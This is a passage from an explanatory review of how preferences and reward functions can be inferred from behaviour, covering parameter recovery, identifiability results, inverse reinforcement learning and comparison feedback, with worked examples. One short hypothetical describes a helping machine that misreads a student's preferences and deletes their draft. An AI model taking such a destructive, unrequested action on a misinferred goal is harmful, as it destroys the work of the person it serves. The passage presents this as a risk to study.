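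Noise-free ratings from the first trials could still distinguish them, so the failure can't be due to this overlap alone. Carrillo and colleagues attribute it to a complex interaction of several factors. They found similar results when outcomes varied in size. A slower rate of forgetting can partly reproduce the effect of mood on perception.

With noise at the level estimated for real participants, the correlations stayed above 0.67 for the baseline and the ordinary weights, but fell below 0.40 for the asymmetry and the effect of mood on perception. Keeping only a quarter of the ratings had a milder effect, lowering the average correlation from 0.91 to 0.86. Filling in the missing ratings by interpolation, a common practice in the field, made recovery worse.

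The baseline was therefore easier to recover than some weights and about as easy as others. The parameters that were hard to recover were those whose effects could be reproduced by changing another parameter.

Prospect theory, the best-known model of how people choose between risky options, has a similar problem. In the usual version, a gain of x euros has the value x^α and a loss of x euros has the value −λ·x^β. The exponents α and β set how quickly people become less sensitive to larger amounts, and λ represents loss aversion, the extra weight on losses. Tversky and Kahneman's standard 1992 estimates are 0.88 for both exponents and 2.25 for λ.

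If we ignore probability distortion, a person with those values and a second person with λ = 1.41, β = 1 and the same α would both accept an even chance of losing 50 euros only if they could win at least 126. For a possible loss of 25 euros, the first person would need a possible win of 63 euros and the second 57, and for a loss of 100 euros, they would need 251 and 277. These required wins differ by only about a tenth, although the second person's λ is more than a third lower. An observer whose gambles all involve losses of around 50 euros could not tell the two people apart.

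Nilsson, Rieskamp and Wagenmakers (2011), in *Hierarchical Bayesian Parameter Estimation for Cumulative Prospect Theory*, examined this problem with a recovery study and real choices. They showed that, when the parameters are unconstrained, the theory can produce loss-averse choices without relying on λ, the parameter meant to represent loss aversion. For example, a person with λ = 1, α = 0.88 and β = 1 would still need a possible win of 85 euros to risk losing 50.

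Unequal exponents also make λ depend on the currency unit. If the observer records amounts in cents, the second person's λ falls from 1.41 to 0.81, although every choice stays the same. A value below 1 would normally be a sign that the person cares less about losses than gains. Researchers often set α equal to β, which removes both the dependence on the unit and the trade-off between λ and a separate exponent for losses, but the resulting λ is reliable only to the extent that the two exponents really are equal.

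The model of Pike and colleagues' gambling task has a loss-aversion parameter and separate risk parameters for gains and losses. Correlations between true and recovered values were 0.60 to 0.75 for loss aversion and choice noise, and higher for the two risk parameters. Only 15 of the 45 choices involved both a possible gain and a possible loss, so the observer had little direct evidence of how participants weighed one against the other.

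### What a recovery correlation hides

The correlation depends on how widely the true values vary as well as on how accurate the estimates are. If the true values have a standard deviation of s and the estimates have independent errors of size e, the correlation is

s / √(s² + e²)

In the earlier calculation with 400 choices and attributes correlated at 0.9, the standard error was 0.10 for the bias and 0.23 for each weight. If the true biases and weights both have a standard deviation of 1 across agents, the correlation between true and estimated values is 0.995 for the bias and 0.97 for each weight. If the biases have a standard deviation of only 0.1, their correlation falls to 0.71, even though the bias's standard error is still less than half that of a weight.

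This matters for the only direct comparison that reports biases and sensitivities separately. Sfeir and colleagues drew the biases from a distribution with a standard deviation of 1 and the sensitivities uniformly from 0.1 to 2 (a standard deviation of 0.55). In the two-class model, the reported R² values therefore imply typical errors of about 0.4 to 0.5 for the biases and 0.3 to 0.4 for the sensitivities. If the biases had varied as little as the sensitivities and their errors had stayed the same, their average R² would have been about 0.3, compared with 0.55 for the sensitivities.

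The errors can't be compared directly either, because the sensitivity is measured per minute. The study shows that an observer could recover both parameters across the simulated ranges, but not that the biases would keep their advantage among drivers with similar biases.

Lockwood and colleagues simulated effort weights (K) from 0 to 1.5, but the medians for real participants were 0.07 when they worked for themselves and 0.15 when they worked for someone else. The correlation of 0.98 between simulated and recovered values was calculated across the whole range, so it doesn't measure how well the method separates two typical participants. Pike and colleagues avoided this problem by simulating from the values they had estimated for real people.

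A correlation also ignores errors that stretch or shift all the estimates. In Sur and Candès's simulation with 800 inputs, the estimated weights were on average 1.5 times their true values. If every weight were overestimated by that same factor, the correlation could still be 1. In Sfeir and colleagues' study, one sensitivity had a correlation of 0.78 but an R² of only 0.42. The squared correlation, 0.61, is higher than the R², so rescaling the estimates would have removed some of their error. For the biases, the two measures nearly matched.

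A high correlation can even come from the prior. Jaffré and colleagues' sensitivity for ratings had a correlation of 0.91, although behaviour alone could not separate it from the scale of the hidden values. Their prior set a rough scale by centring the values of rewards on 5 and those of punishments and efforts on −5, which made it possible to estimate the sensitivity from the ratings. The simulated people's values were drawn from earlier fits of the same model, so they matched this prior, but other people's values may not.

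Pike and colleagues report a correlation of exactly 1 for a task with 300 choices between slot machines, and explain that the model has an exact solution and needs no fitting. An exact solution removes errors in the search for the best estimate, but random choices should still cause sampling error. A perfect correlation is therefore hard to reconcile with a test on newly simulated choices, which is a reason to check how the test worked.

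Separate correlations for each parameter can also hide trade-offs between parameters. Jaffré and colleagues simulated groups that differed in only one of the weights for incentive, effort cost and fatigue, and looked for differences in all three. With the largest groups and the largest differences, they wrongly found a difference in another weight in up to 34 per cent of simulations, mainly because effort cost and fatigue were confused. Such an error might lead a clinician to treat the wrong problem. Larger groups did not help, because they also made it easier to detect differences that the model had assigned to the wrong weight.

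Most recovery tests fit the same model that produced the data. For the handgrip task, Jaffré and colleagues instead changed either the cost function or the function linking effort to performance. The correlations stayed near 0.9 for incentive and effort cost and were about 0.4 for fatigue. This is better evidence than an ordinary recovery test provides, but the alternative models were close variants of the original. Jaffré and colleagues accept that recovery would fail if the true model were different enough.

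Results from real people suggest that this limitation matters. In Pike and colleagues' moving-dots task, three of the four parameters had an estimated test–retest reliability of zero after two weeks, although at least two of those three had recovered well in simulation. Parameters with similar names were also often only weakly related across tasks. In Jaffré and colleagues' study, the incentive weight from the handgrip task had no significant correlation (−0.11) with the average value people gave to rewards in the other tasks. Both measures had recovery correlations of about 0.9 in simulation. An observer can therefore estimate a weight accurately in one task without having evidence that it describes how much the person cares about rewards elsewhere.

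## Can a systematic error be told apart from a preference?

An observer can measure a tenant's lean towards the top of the page, b, by showing each pair of flats in both orders, but this doesn't reveal the cause. Three tenants can have the same b for different reasons. One may click on the first flat out of habit. Another may believe, rightly or wrongly, that the agency lists its better flats first. A third may dislike reading listings so much that they would rather pay more than look at a second one.

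The cause of a lean matters to anyone who wants to help. Suppose two flats are equally close to work and the top one costs 50 euros more. The tenant in the running example, whose lean is worth 80 euros, picks the top flat 54 per cent of the time. If the lean is a habit, each of those choices wastes 50 euros. If it comes from a dislike of reading, they may be the right choices for this tenant. Rawat and Rust (2026) make a similar point about economics in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. A statistical summary of behaviour can predict some effects of a new policy, but an economist who wants to know whether the policy makes people better off has to infer what they want.

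### One set of bids, six explanations

Suppose a person bids for chocolate in an auction whose rules make it best to bid what the bar is worth to them. They value their favourite kind at 40 euros and the other kind at 30. Before each auction, the announcer mentions a random number, either 60 or 0, and then describes the bar as "sweet" if it is milk chocolate and "sour" if it is dark. Hearing 60 raises the person's bid by 10 euros, and hearing 0 lowers it by 10. Psychologists call this effect of an irrelevant number anchoring.

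| Number and description | Bid if they prefer milk | Bid if they prefer dark |
|---|---|---|
| 60, sweet | €50 | €40 |
| 0, sweet | €30 | €20 |
| 60, sour | €40 | €50 |
| 0, sour | €20 | €30 |

Suppose the observer sees the bids in the middle column. They average 40 euros for milk and 30 for dark, and the random number moves them by exactly 10. The observer has recovered every number in the model, but still can't tell which ones reflect preferences and which reflect errors.

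A second bidder could make the same bids without any error, because they enjoy naming a price close to a number they have just heard and that enjoyment is worth 10 euros to them. A third values milk chocolate at 30 euros and dark at 40, but hearing the milk described as "sweet" adds 10 euros to their bid, and hearing the dark described as "sour" takes 10 off. They bid 40 for milk and 30 for dark, just like someone who prefers milk. Their reaction to the words may be an error, or the words may change how much they enjoy the chocolate.

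The effect of the number can be an error or a taste. The gap between milk and dark can come from a taste for milk, a mistaken reaction to words or a genuine reaction to them. These make six possible combinations, and choosing among them takes log2(6) ≈ 2.6 bits of information that the bids do not contain.

### Any reward fits any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that the problem is general. They divide an agent into two parts. The reward function R gives each action in each situation a number between −1 and 1. The planner p turns a reward function into a policy, a rule that gives the agent's action in every situation. All the agent's habits, false beliefs and errors belong to the planner. The observer knows the policy π and looks for pairs of planner and reward function for which p(R) = π.

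Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer knows the agent's policy perfectly. The policy covers every situation in the agent's environment, so it already includes the result of any experiment the observer could run there.

"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) proves that for every policy π and every reward function, some planner turns that reward into π. The planner can ignore the reward and always return π. Behaviour alone therefore rules out no reward function. This ambiguity is worse than the one that remains when the observer knows how the agent plans, because watching the agent in more environments need not reduce it.

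Acting on the wrong reward can also lead to high regret, which is the difference between the best achievable reward and the reward obtained. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues, which implies that whatever an assistant does, some reward function gives it at least half of the largest possible regret. Suppose the assistant must choose once between options A and B. If it takes A when A is worth −1 and B is worth 1, its regret is 2, the maximum. Tossing a coin limits the expected regret to 1, and no other strategy has a better worst case.

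Three compatible pairs are especially easy to construct. For the chocolate bidder, they are as follows.

| Planner | Reward | The bidder it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the reward and always produces these bids | 0 for everything | Wants nothing |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for the bid actually made in each situation, 0 for any other | Wants to make exactly these bids and never errs |
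| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for the bid actually made, 0 for any other | Hates these bids and always does what it likes least |

Armstrong and Mindermann call these pairs degenerate. They predict every bid perfectly, and none of them mentions chocolate.

### Why simplicity does not help

When many explanations fit the data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a pair's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it, which is called its Kolmogorov complexity.

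Running the planner on the reward in any compatible pair produces the policy, so the shortest program for a pair can be only slightly shorter than the shortest program for the policy. Each degenerate pair needs only a few more lines than a program for the policy. For the second one, these lines would give a reward of 1 if the action matches the policy and 0 otherwise, then choose the action with the highest reward. All three degenerate pairs are therefore close to the minimum length, and no sensible pair can be much simpler.

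Choosing the simplest explanation also does not distinguish a reward from its opposite. Suppose the sensible account is that the bidder likes milk chocolate and is prone to anchoring. If we reverse the sign of the reward and have the planner reverse it again before planning, the new account implies that the bidder dislikes everything we thought they liked. Yet it predicts the same bids, and its program is only two minus signs longer.

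Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible pair is much more complex than the degenerate ones. A sensible pair has to specify how strong each error is in each situation, including why anchoring seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. It also depends on what counts as rational. People's judgements about that differ between cultures and individuals, and even one person's can change with the order of the questions. The sensible pair would then contain the policy plus many additions like the 2.6 bits in the chocolate example. If each extra bit halves an explanation's prior probability, ten extra bits make it about 1,000 times less probable.

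The conjecture is less secure than the theorem, because the length of a program depends on the programming language. Somebody could invent a language in which the program for the sensible pair is the single character 0. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages by requiring that basic operations, such as reversing a sign, have short programs, but they rely on intuition to judge what counts as short. The result about opposite rewards does not depend on the conjecture. In any language where reversing two signs takes little code, a preference for simplicity leaves the opposite reward about as probable as the sensible one.

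Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. Adding the program's running time to its length still leaves the first degenerate pair near the minimum, because that planner doesn't use the reward. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex would exclude all three pairs, but not a mixture that uses the first pair in some situations and the second in the rest.

### What people assume about one another

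People often agree about what others want and where they go wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that do not come from observation. These "normative assumptions" concern which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour.

In one of their examples, Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a full house. Only one pair of cards would give Bob a better hand, but he has been betting very confidently. Alice calls. She may want the money and think, based on the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want Bob to win because she is attracted to him, and have concluded from his confidence that he will. The two rewards are exact opposites, but both lead her to call.

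We could try to tell an error from a preference by watching Alice play when she knows Bob's cards. If she then calls only with the better hand, most of us would conclude that she wants the money. But Armstrong and Mindermann point out that this inference relies on many normative assumptions, for instance that she pursues the same goal in both games and is competent at it. An observer who could read Alice's decision procedure might see whether she estimates her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner. The observer would still have to know what each variable stands for.

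The same applies to the chocolate bidder. Describing the dark bar as "full-bodied" instead of "sour" would show whether the description affects the bid, but only an observer who already knows which words make chocolate sound appealing would think to try it. The experiment is still worth running, though Armstrong and Mindermann's result means that it has to be combined with assumptions about people. They expect that fairly weak assumptions might be enough.

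### Assuming a limited family of errors

One approach is to list the errors a person might make and infer errors and preferences together. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) models a person who walks through a grid of streets to find somewhere to eat. The unknowns are the value of each restaurant to the person, their beliefs about which are open, the randomness of their choices and how they discount the future. A reward d steps away counts for 1/(1 + kd) of its full value, where a larger k means more impatience.

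Hyperbolic discounting makes nearby temptations disproportionately strong. A naive walker, who does not foresee this, sets off for a vegetarian café by the shortest route, comes to a donut shop on the way and goes in. A sophisticated walker foresees the temptation and takes a longer route to avoid the shop. The model infers from the naive walker's path that either the choices are very noisy or the walker is naive and values the café somewhat more than the donuts. A naive walker who valued the café much more would have walked past the shop.

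In another test, the walker ended up at the donut shop twice and at the café once, by the long route. A model without inconsistent discounting infers a preference for donuts and attributes the visit to the café to noise. Evans and colleagues' model gave a probability of 0.59 that the walker preferred the café. Of 50 people who saw the same three walks, 54 per cent thought the walker preferred the café.

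This is weak evidence for the agreement that Evans and colleagues see between the model and people. They give the human figure a 95 per cent interval of plus or minus 7 points, which includes an even split. If each person gave one answer, 7 points is one standard error, and the interval should be about twice as wide.

Two other experiments show how much the explanation depends on what the observer already knows. When 120 people knew that the walker had accurate information and had previously gone to the café, they rated giving in to temptation, or avoiding it, as the best explanation of the walks. Another 71 people, who did not have that background, more often mentioned preferences and false beliefs. They wrote, for example, that the walker did not know there was a closer donut shop, or had been heading for a noodle shop and found it closed. The model ranked the same three kinds of explanation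 highest.

These experiments test whether the model's inferences match people's. They can't test whether those inferences are correct, because the walker had no real preferences to recover. The experiments also don't contradict Armstrong and Mindermann. Evans and colleagues left the degenerate planners out of the family, and that choice is a normative assumption.

### Learning the errors from data

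In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) trained a neural network to imitate the agent's planner, including any errors it made. They then searched for the reward that would make the network reproduce the observed behaviour. They assumed that the agent plans in the same way in similar tasks. They also assumed either that the observer knows the true reward in some of the tasks or that the agent is close to optimal.

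Unlike Evans and colleagues, Shah and colleagues could check their inferences, because they simulated the agents. The 12 kinds of agent included some that looked only a few steps ahead, some that were overconfident about where a move would take them, and noisy versions of each. The agents moved around 14-by-14 grids with seven rewarding or punishing squares. Shah and colleagues inferred a reward for each grid, found the best plan for that reward, and calculated what percentage of the maximum true reward the plan earned.

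The table compares the two learning methods with an exact calculation that simply assumes a near-optimal agent.

| Simulated agent | Exact planner, near-optimal agent assumed | Learned planner, some rewards known | Learned planner, started from optimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 98.1 | 86.9 | 88.5 |
| Naive discounter | 96.1 | 91.1 | 87.5 |
| Short-sighted | 87.5 | 81.0 | 82.6 |
| Overconfident | 97.5 | 82.1 | 86.7 |
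| Noisy | 8.7 | 91.4 | 91.3 |
| Noisy naive discounter | 47.7 | 98.5 | 75.8 |
| Noisy and overconfident | 8.7 | 79.2 | 86.3 |
| Average of all 12 | 71.9 | 89.5 | 86.4 |

Shah and colleagues conclude that the benefit of learning the errors is "dwarfed" by the inaccuracy of a neural network as a planner. This is true of the agents without noise, since the exact planner did better than the network for all of them even though it ignored their systematic errors. For most of the noisy agents, the exact planner did far worse. In these grids, ignoring a systematic error often did little harm, but misjudging the noise did much more.

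When networks did all the planning, learning the agent's errors worked better than assuming a fixed model. Networks trained to imitate an optimal agent averaged 67.0 per cent, and those trained to imitate a noisily rational one averaged 79.7 per cent.

One version trained the planner and the reward together without starting from an optimal agent. It correctly predicted 72 per cent of the optimal agent's moves on grids with new walls, compared with 64 per cent for the version that started from optimal. But planning with the rewards it inferred earned only 2.6 per cent of the maximum. Its combination of planner and reward fitted the behaviour but was useless as an account of what the agent wanted, much as Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem would lead us to expect.

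### When the assumed errors are wrong

An observer who lists the possible errors may leave out the right one. Shah and colleagues describe a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline after several late nights because they underestimated the work. If impatience is the only error on the observer's list, the observer might infer that the student enjoys writing through the night. A machine trying to help might then delete the draft so the student can write it again.

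*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) examines mistakes about which options a person had. If a shopper could not properly evaluate the cheaper of two packages, an observer who overlooks this will conclude that the shopper likes flashy packaging. Similarly, a tenant who sees only the top flat on a small screen may appear to strongly prefer flats at the top of the page. In the most extreme case, the person's choice is the worst, under their true reward, of the options the observer thinks they had, so the observer's estimate moves towards the opposite reward. Some of these mistakes do more harm than others, so an observer who is unsure about the options can choose to err in the safer direction.

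Hong and Bhatia (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove that a small error in the model of a person can produce an arbitrarily large error in the inferred reward, if an adversary designs the model's error. They also give conditions, which they consider reasonable, under which the error in the reward is at most proportional to the error in the model. Under those conditions, a more accurate psychological model gives more accurate inferences about the reward.

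A systematic error can even help an observer who knows about it to infer a preference. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) gives an example with two rewards near a dangerous hole. A rational person keeps away whatever the rewards are worth, so their behaviour doesn't reveal which one they prefer. An over-optimistic person takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, which reveals their preference to an observer who knows they are over-optimistic.

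### A distorted view or a different world

A person can also plan correctly from distorted experience. In *From Observation to Intervention*, Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026) model a user who repeatedly chooses between slot machines and learns from the results. The user may mistake some losses for wins, or some wins for losses. If a machine pays out with probability μ, and the user perceives a win correctly with probability u and mistakes a loss for a win with probability v, the machine appears to the user to pay out with probability uμ + v(1 − μ).

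Suppose two machines pay out 30 and 70 per cent of the time, and the user sees every win correctly but mistakes half the losses for wins. The machines then appear to pay out 65 and 85 per cent of the time. An accurate user with the same initial beliefs would behave the same way on machines that really did pay out at those rates. An observer who sees only which machine the user picks therefore can't tell the two users apart. In Biechy and colleagues' simulations, several classifiers guessed the user's type from up to 800 choices and were right half the time. An observer who also saw the payouts could tell the two users apart.

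Confirmation bias leads people to discount evidence against what they already believe, and the distortion grows with their confidence. If the observer makes a user's favoured machine lose repeatedly, a biased user keeps playing it, while an accurate one gives it up. In one simulated setting, 16 forced losses in a row were enough to separate the two types well. A gentler procedure, which interfered only when the user chose the machine voluntarily, took 27 rounds.

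Intervening does not always distinguish a biased user from an accurate one. If the biased user overlooks some wins but recognises every loss (v = 0), both users see forced losses the same way, so the observer cannot use those losses to tell them apart. Whether confirmation bias can be identified without interventions remains an open question. Biechy and colleagues tested simulated users, not people, and say fabricating outcomes for real users should be strictly prohibited.

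### Beliefs and costs in perception

Perception researchers face the same problem with Bayesian observers, which are models of a person who makes the best use of uncertain evidence. Such a model combines the person's prior and likelihood with a loss function, which measures how bad each mistake is. The person chooses the answer with the lowest expected loss.

Suppose two tenants, Ann and Ben, glance at a map and have to say whether a journey takes 20 or 40 minutes. Ann believes the two times are equally common, but she considers it three times as bad to mistake a 40-minute journey for a 20-minute one as the reverse. Ben considers both mistakes equally bad, but believes 40-minute journeys are three times as common. For each possible time, both multiply its prior probability by the likelihood of what they saw and by how bad the mistake would be if they chose the other time. The prior and the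 severity of the mistake together favour 40 minutes by a factor of three for both of them, so they give the same answer after every glance. If the two times are in fact equally common, Ben favours 40 minutes because of a false belief and Ann does so because of a preference.

Their lean towards "40" is a bias term of ln 3, or about 1.1 in log-odds. The observer can measure this total precisely, but can't tell how much of it comes from belief and how much from the loss attached to each error. Acerbi, Ma and Vijayakumar state the general rule in *A Framework for Testing Identifiability of Bayesian Models of Perception*. The prior, the likelihood and the loss can each be multiplied by a function of the true value without changing the best response, as long as the product of the three functions is constant.

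An experimenter can restrict this freedom by paying people according to a known loss function, measuring one part in a separate task, or assuming a particular form for one of them. Suppose people estimate a journey time in minutes, and the loss depends only on the size and direction of the error. Carl expects journeys to average 30 minutes and minds overestimates and underestimates equally. Dora expects an average of 20 minutes but minds underestimates about three times as much as overestimates. Both priors and the noise in what they see are normal, each with a standard deviation of 10 minutes. Carl and Dora both report half of what they see plus 15 minutes.

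If a blurrier map doubles the noise, Carl reports a fifth of what he sees plus 24 minutes, and Dora reports a fifth of what she sees plus 22.3 minutes. Their reports differ because the prior's influence grows faster with uncertainty than the allowance for costly underestimates does. The observer can therefore separate belief from cost by varying the noise, if the assumptions about their form are right. The 1.7-minute difference is small compared with the 4-minute spread of each person's reports, so even an observer who knew everything else would need about 20 judgements from the blurred map to detect it clearly. Ann's and Ben's reports would still match at any level of noise, because nothing restricts how their costs depend on the true journey time.

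Acerbi and colleagues studied two realistic designs by calculating which parameter settings would give nearly the same responses as a simulated person. In the first, the person reproduces time intervals from two ranges, 494 to 847 and 847 to 1,200 milliseconds, with 500 trials in each. The recovered priors were poor and generally too narrow, because noise in perceiving an interval was hard to distinguish from noise in pressing the button. Using 1,000 trials from a single range helped only slightly. Measuring the button-press noise separately made the recovered priors fairly reliable.

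In the second design, the person judges the speed of moving patterns at high and low contrast, which provides two levels of noise. The analysis recovered the prior for slow speeds well, even when it allowed for the person being wrong about their own noise. Both results are theoretical and depend on the simulated person resembling a real one.

Switching people between two pairs of prior and cost can help show whether they represent the prior and the cost separately, even when both pairs call for identical responses. Sohn and Jazayeri used this method in *Validating model-based Bayesian integration using prior–cost metamers* (2021). Someone who has only learned which responses work has no reason to change after the switch, while someone who represents the prior and the cost separately has to relearn both and may respond differently in the meantime. Sohn and Jazayeri found support for separate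 representations when people reproduced time intervals, but not when they corrected their movements for rotated visual feedback. The evidence came from how people responded while relearning, since their settled responses were the same before and after the switch.

### Present bias and long-run patience

Overvaluing the present is a systematic error that an observer can measure unusually well if the agent faces the right choices. Shah and colleagues note that people typically prefer 110 dollars in 31 days to 100 dollars in 30 days. Thirty days later, some of them take 100 dollars now over 110 tomorrow. An agent with a constant discount factor, as in the standard models that Rawat and Rust survey, would never reverse its preference this way.

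A common simplification in economics describes discounting with two numbers, δ and β. A payment after d days is worth δ^d times its amount, where δ is the long-run discount factor, and any payment that is not immediate is also multiplied by β. Present bias means that β is below 1.

Choices between two future dates reveal δ, because β multiplies both options and cancels. If a person is indifferent between 100 dollars in 30 days and 101 in 31 days, δ is 100/101, or about 0.99. Once δ is known, β can be found from choices between now and later. If the same person is indifferent between 100 dollars now and 125 tomorrow, βδ is 0.8, so β is about 0.81.

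An observer can also separate β from δ using only choices between now and later, provided that the delays vary. The logarithm of the discount factor for a delay of d days is ln β + d·ln δ, so ln β acts as a bias term and ln δ as a weight on the delay. If every later payment comes after exactly 30 days, the observer cannot separate them. The person above discounts such a payment to 60 per cent of its value, and so does someone with no present bias and a δ of 0.983. A payment that comes tomorrow distinguishes the two people, because the first needs 125 dollars to give up 100 now and the second needs only 102.

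These calculations assume that the observer knows how the person values the payments. In daily life, the immediate and later rewards are often different things. Someone who eats a donut today may be present-biased, or may care little about their health. Suppose they choose a salad when ordering for next week and a donut when ordering for today. If their tastes and circumstances are the same on both days, only a β below 1 explains the reversal, however much they value donuts and health.

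In longer tasks, the observer may not get such clean comparisons. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that when an agent discounts hyperbolically, or in another non-exponential way, its behaviour generally does not reveal enough about its reward to identify the policy that would be best for it.

Even a precise estimate of β does not show that a person is making an error. Suppose someone has no present bias but thinks any promised payment has a 19 per cent chance of never arriving. They multiply every future payment by 0.81, just like the present-biased person. They also switch to the 100 dollars once it is available immediately, because it is then certain, while tomorrow's payment is not.

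A person's willingness to restrict their own later choices can distinguish present bias from distrust of the payer. A present-biased person who foresees that their preference will reverse may give something up to prevent the reversal, like the sophisticated walker who takes the long way round the donut shop. A person who doubts the payer has no reason to do this, because they expect to agree with their later choice. However, a naive person with present bias would not take such precautions either, so an observer who sees none still cannot tell whether the person is impatient or distrustful.

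## What does the behaviour of an agent that plans ahead reveal about its goals?

A tenant walking home from work makes a choice at every corner, unlike one picking a flat from a page of listings, who chooses only once. The value of each turn depends on where it leads, so one goal influences many choices. This gives an observer more evidence about the goal, but planning also creates new ways for different goals to produce the same behaviour.

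Researchers usually describe such tasks as Markov decision processes. At each step the agent is in a state, such as a street corner, and takes an action, such as turning left. The transition probabilities give the chance of each possible next state. Here the reward function R(s, a, s′) can depend on the current state s, the action a and the next state s′. A reward t steps away counts for γ^t of its full value, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy maximizes the expected total of discounted rewards.

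Inverse reinforcement learning reverses the usual problem of finding a good policy for a given reward function: it infers the reward function from an agent's observed policy. The observer needs a model of how the agent turns rewards into choices. Without one, as Armstrong and Mindermann proved, any reward function could explain the policy, because the agent's rationality is unknown. Even with the right model, some reward functions remain indistinguishable.

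### A weight that no behaviour reveals

Suppose the tenant's office is three blocks from home, γ is 0.9, and arriving home is worth 10. The direct route takes three steps, so its total is 0.9² × 10 = 8.1. A longer route goes one block towards home, one block back to a bakery, and then three blocks home. If the bakery is worth w, this route's total is 0.9⁴ × 10 + 0.9w, or 6.56 + 0.9w. An optimal tenant takes the longer route if w is more than 1.71.

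The tenant may also enjoy getting closer to home. To allow for this, the observer adds a progress signal with a weight c. The signal is d − 0.9d′ for a step from d blocks away to d′ blocks away. On the direct route it is 1.2, 1.1 and 1.0, which adds up to 3 after discounting. On the bakery route it is 1.2, −0.7, 1.2, 1.1 and 1.0, which also adds up to 3 after discounting. A tenant who stood outside the office forever would get 0.3 per step, for a discounted total of 0.3/(1 − 0.9) = 3. The progress signal therefore adds 3c to every plan and never affects which one is best, so the tenant's walks are consistent with any value of c, including 0, 100 and −100.

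This is an example of potential shaping, which Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, trace to a 1999 paper by Ng and others. Take any function Φ that gives a number to each state, with 0 for states where the task ends, and add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each step. Over a whole trajectory (a sequence of states and actions), the additions come to

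[γΦ(s1) − Φ(s0)] + γ[γΦ(s2) − Φ(s1)] + γ²[γΦ(s3) − Φ(s2)] + … = −Φ(s0)

The γΦ(s1) in the first bracket cancels the −γΦ(s1) from the second, and later terms cancel in the same way. After n steps, only γ^n·Φ(sn) − Φ(s0) remains, and the first term shrinks to zero as n grows. The total depends only on where the agent starts, so the best policy stays the same. In the example, Φ is minus the distance from home.

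Suppose the reward is a weighted sum w1·f1 + … + wk·fk, and the last feature has the form γφ(s′) − φ(s). That feature contributes −wk·φ(s0) to the total whatever the agent does, so wk can take any value without changing the agent's behaviour. If no single feature has this form but some weighted combination does, adding any multiple of that combination's coefficients to the weights also leaves the behaviour unchanged.

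The signal has to have exactly this form. If it were d − d′, its total would be 2.71 on the direct route and 2.30 on the bakery route, so the weight would affect the tenant's choices. If it gave 1 for each block closer to home and subtracted nothing for each block farther away, pacing back and forth forever would total 5.26. A tenant with a large weight on that signal would never get home, which the observer would soon notice.

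### Optimal agents and noisy agents

The most common model of a noisy planner is Boltzmann rationality, which applies the softmax rule to whole plans. Let Q(s, a) be the expected total reward from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. The agent takes each action with probability proportional to exp(βQ(s, a)), where β is 1/T. Potential shaping lowers Q by Φ(s) for every action in state s, so it doesn't change the differences in Q between actions or, therefore, their probabilities.

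Skalse and colleagues prove that, when β is known, a Boltzmann-rational agent's policy determines the reward except for potential shaping and changes that move reward between an action's possible results while keeping its expected reward the same. Suppose the tenant can also take a bus that is on time half the time. If a punctual ride is worth 4 and a late one 0, the bus is worth 2 on average. It is also worth 2 on average to a tenant who values a punctual ride at 0 and a late one at 4, perhaps because they like reading at the bus stop. The two tenants take the bus equally often. Skalse and colleagues find exactly the same ambiguity in agents that maximise reward plus a bonus for keeping their choices random, another common model of noisy behaviour.

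An optimal agent reveals much less. A tenant who always walks straight home shows that w is below 1.71, but w could be 1.7 or −1,000. In general, the observer can assign any value to each state and then choose rewards so that the best actions achieve exactly that value and all others fall short by any amount. Even learning which actions are best requires the agent to sometimes take every action that is tied for best. If it always picks the same one, the observer can't tell whether the others are equally good or worse.

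If an agent's choices are noisy, how often it takes worse actions shows how much less they are worth to it than the best one. At the corner two blocks from home, walking on is worth 9 and turning back to the bakery is worth w + 7.29, provided that w is below 1.71. With β = 1, the log-odds of turning back are w − 1.71. A tenant who turns back 15 per cent of the time doesn't care about the bakery, and one who turns back 33 per cent of the time values it at 1. The observer must know β to calculate this, because multiplying all the rewards by a number and dividing β by it leaves the behaviour unchanged, as in the model of a single choice.

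### Asking for comparisons

An observer can also show someone two trajectories and ask which is better, instead of watching them act. These comparisons are a common source of data for training AI systems from human feedback. The usual model applies the same softmax rule, so the probability that the person prefers one trajectory rises with how much more total reward it has than the other.

| What the observer sees | What can still vary in the reward |
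|---|---|
| An optimal policy | Anything that leaves the same actions optimal |
| A Boltzmann-rational policy, β known | Potential shaping; how reward is divided between an action's possible results |
| Noisy comparisons of parts of trajectories, β known | Only rewards for steps that cannot happen |
| Noisy comparisons of complete trajectories, β known | Potential shaping with the same Φ at every starting state; rewards for steps the agent can never reach |
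| Error-free choices between lotteries over complete trajectories | As in the row above, plus the overall scale |

Even the weight on progress, c, can be learned by comparing parts of a walk. A tenant asked to choose between walking one block towards home and not walking at all will choose each half the time if c is 0. If c is 1, the block is worth 1.2 and they will choose it 77 per cent of the time. Comparing complete walks from the same office reveals nothing about c, because each total includes the same 3c. Adding a second office five blocks from home would help, since walks from there include 5c.

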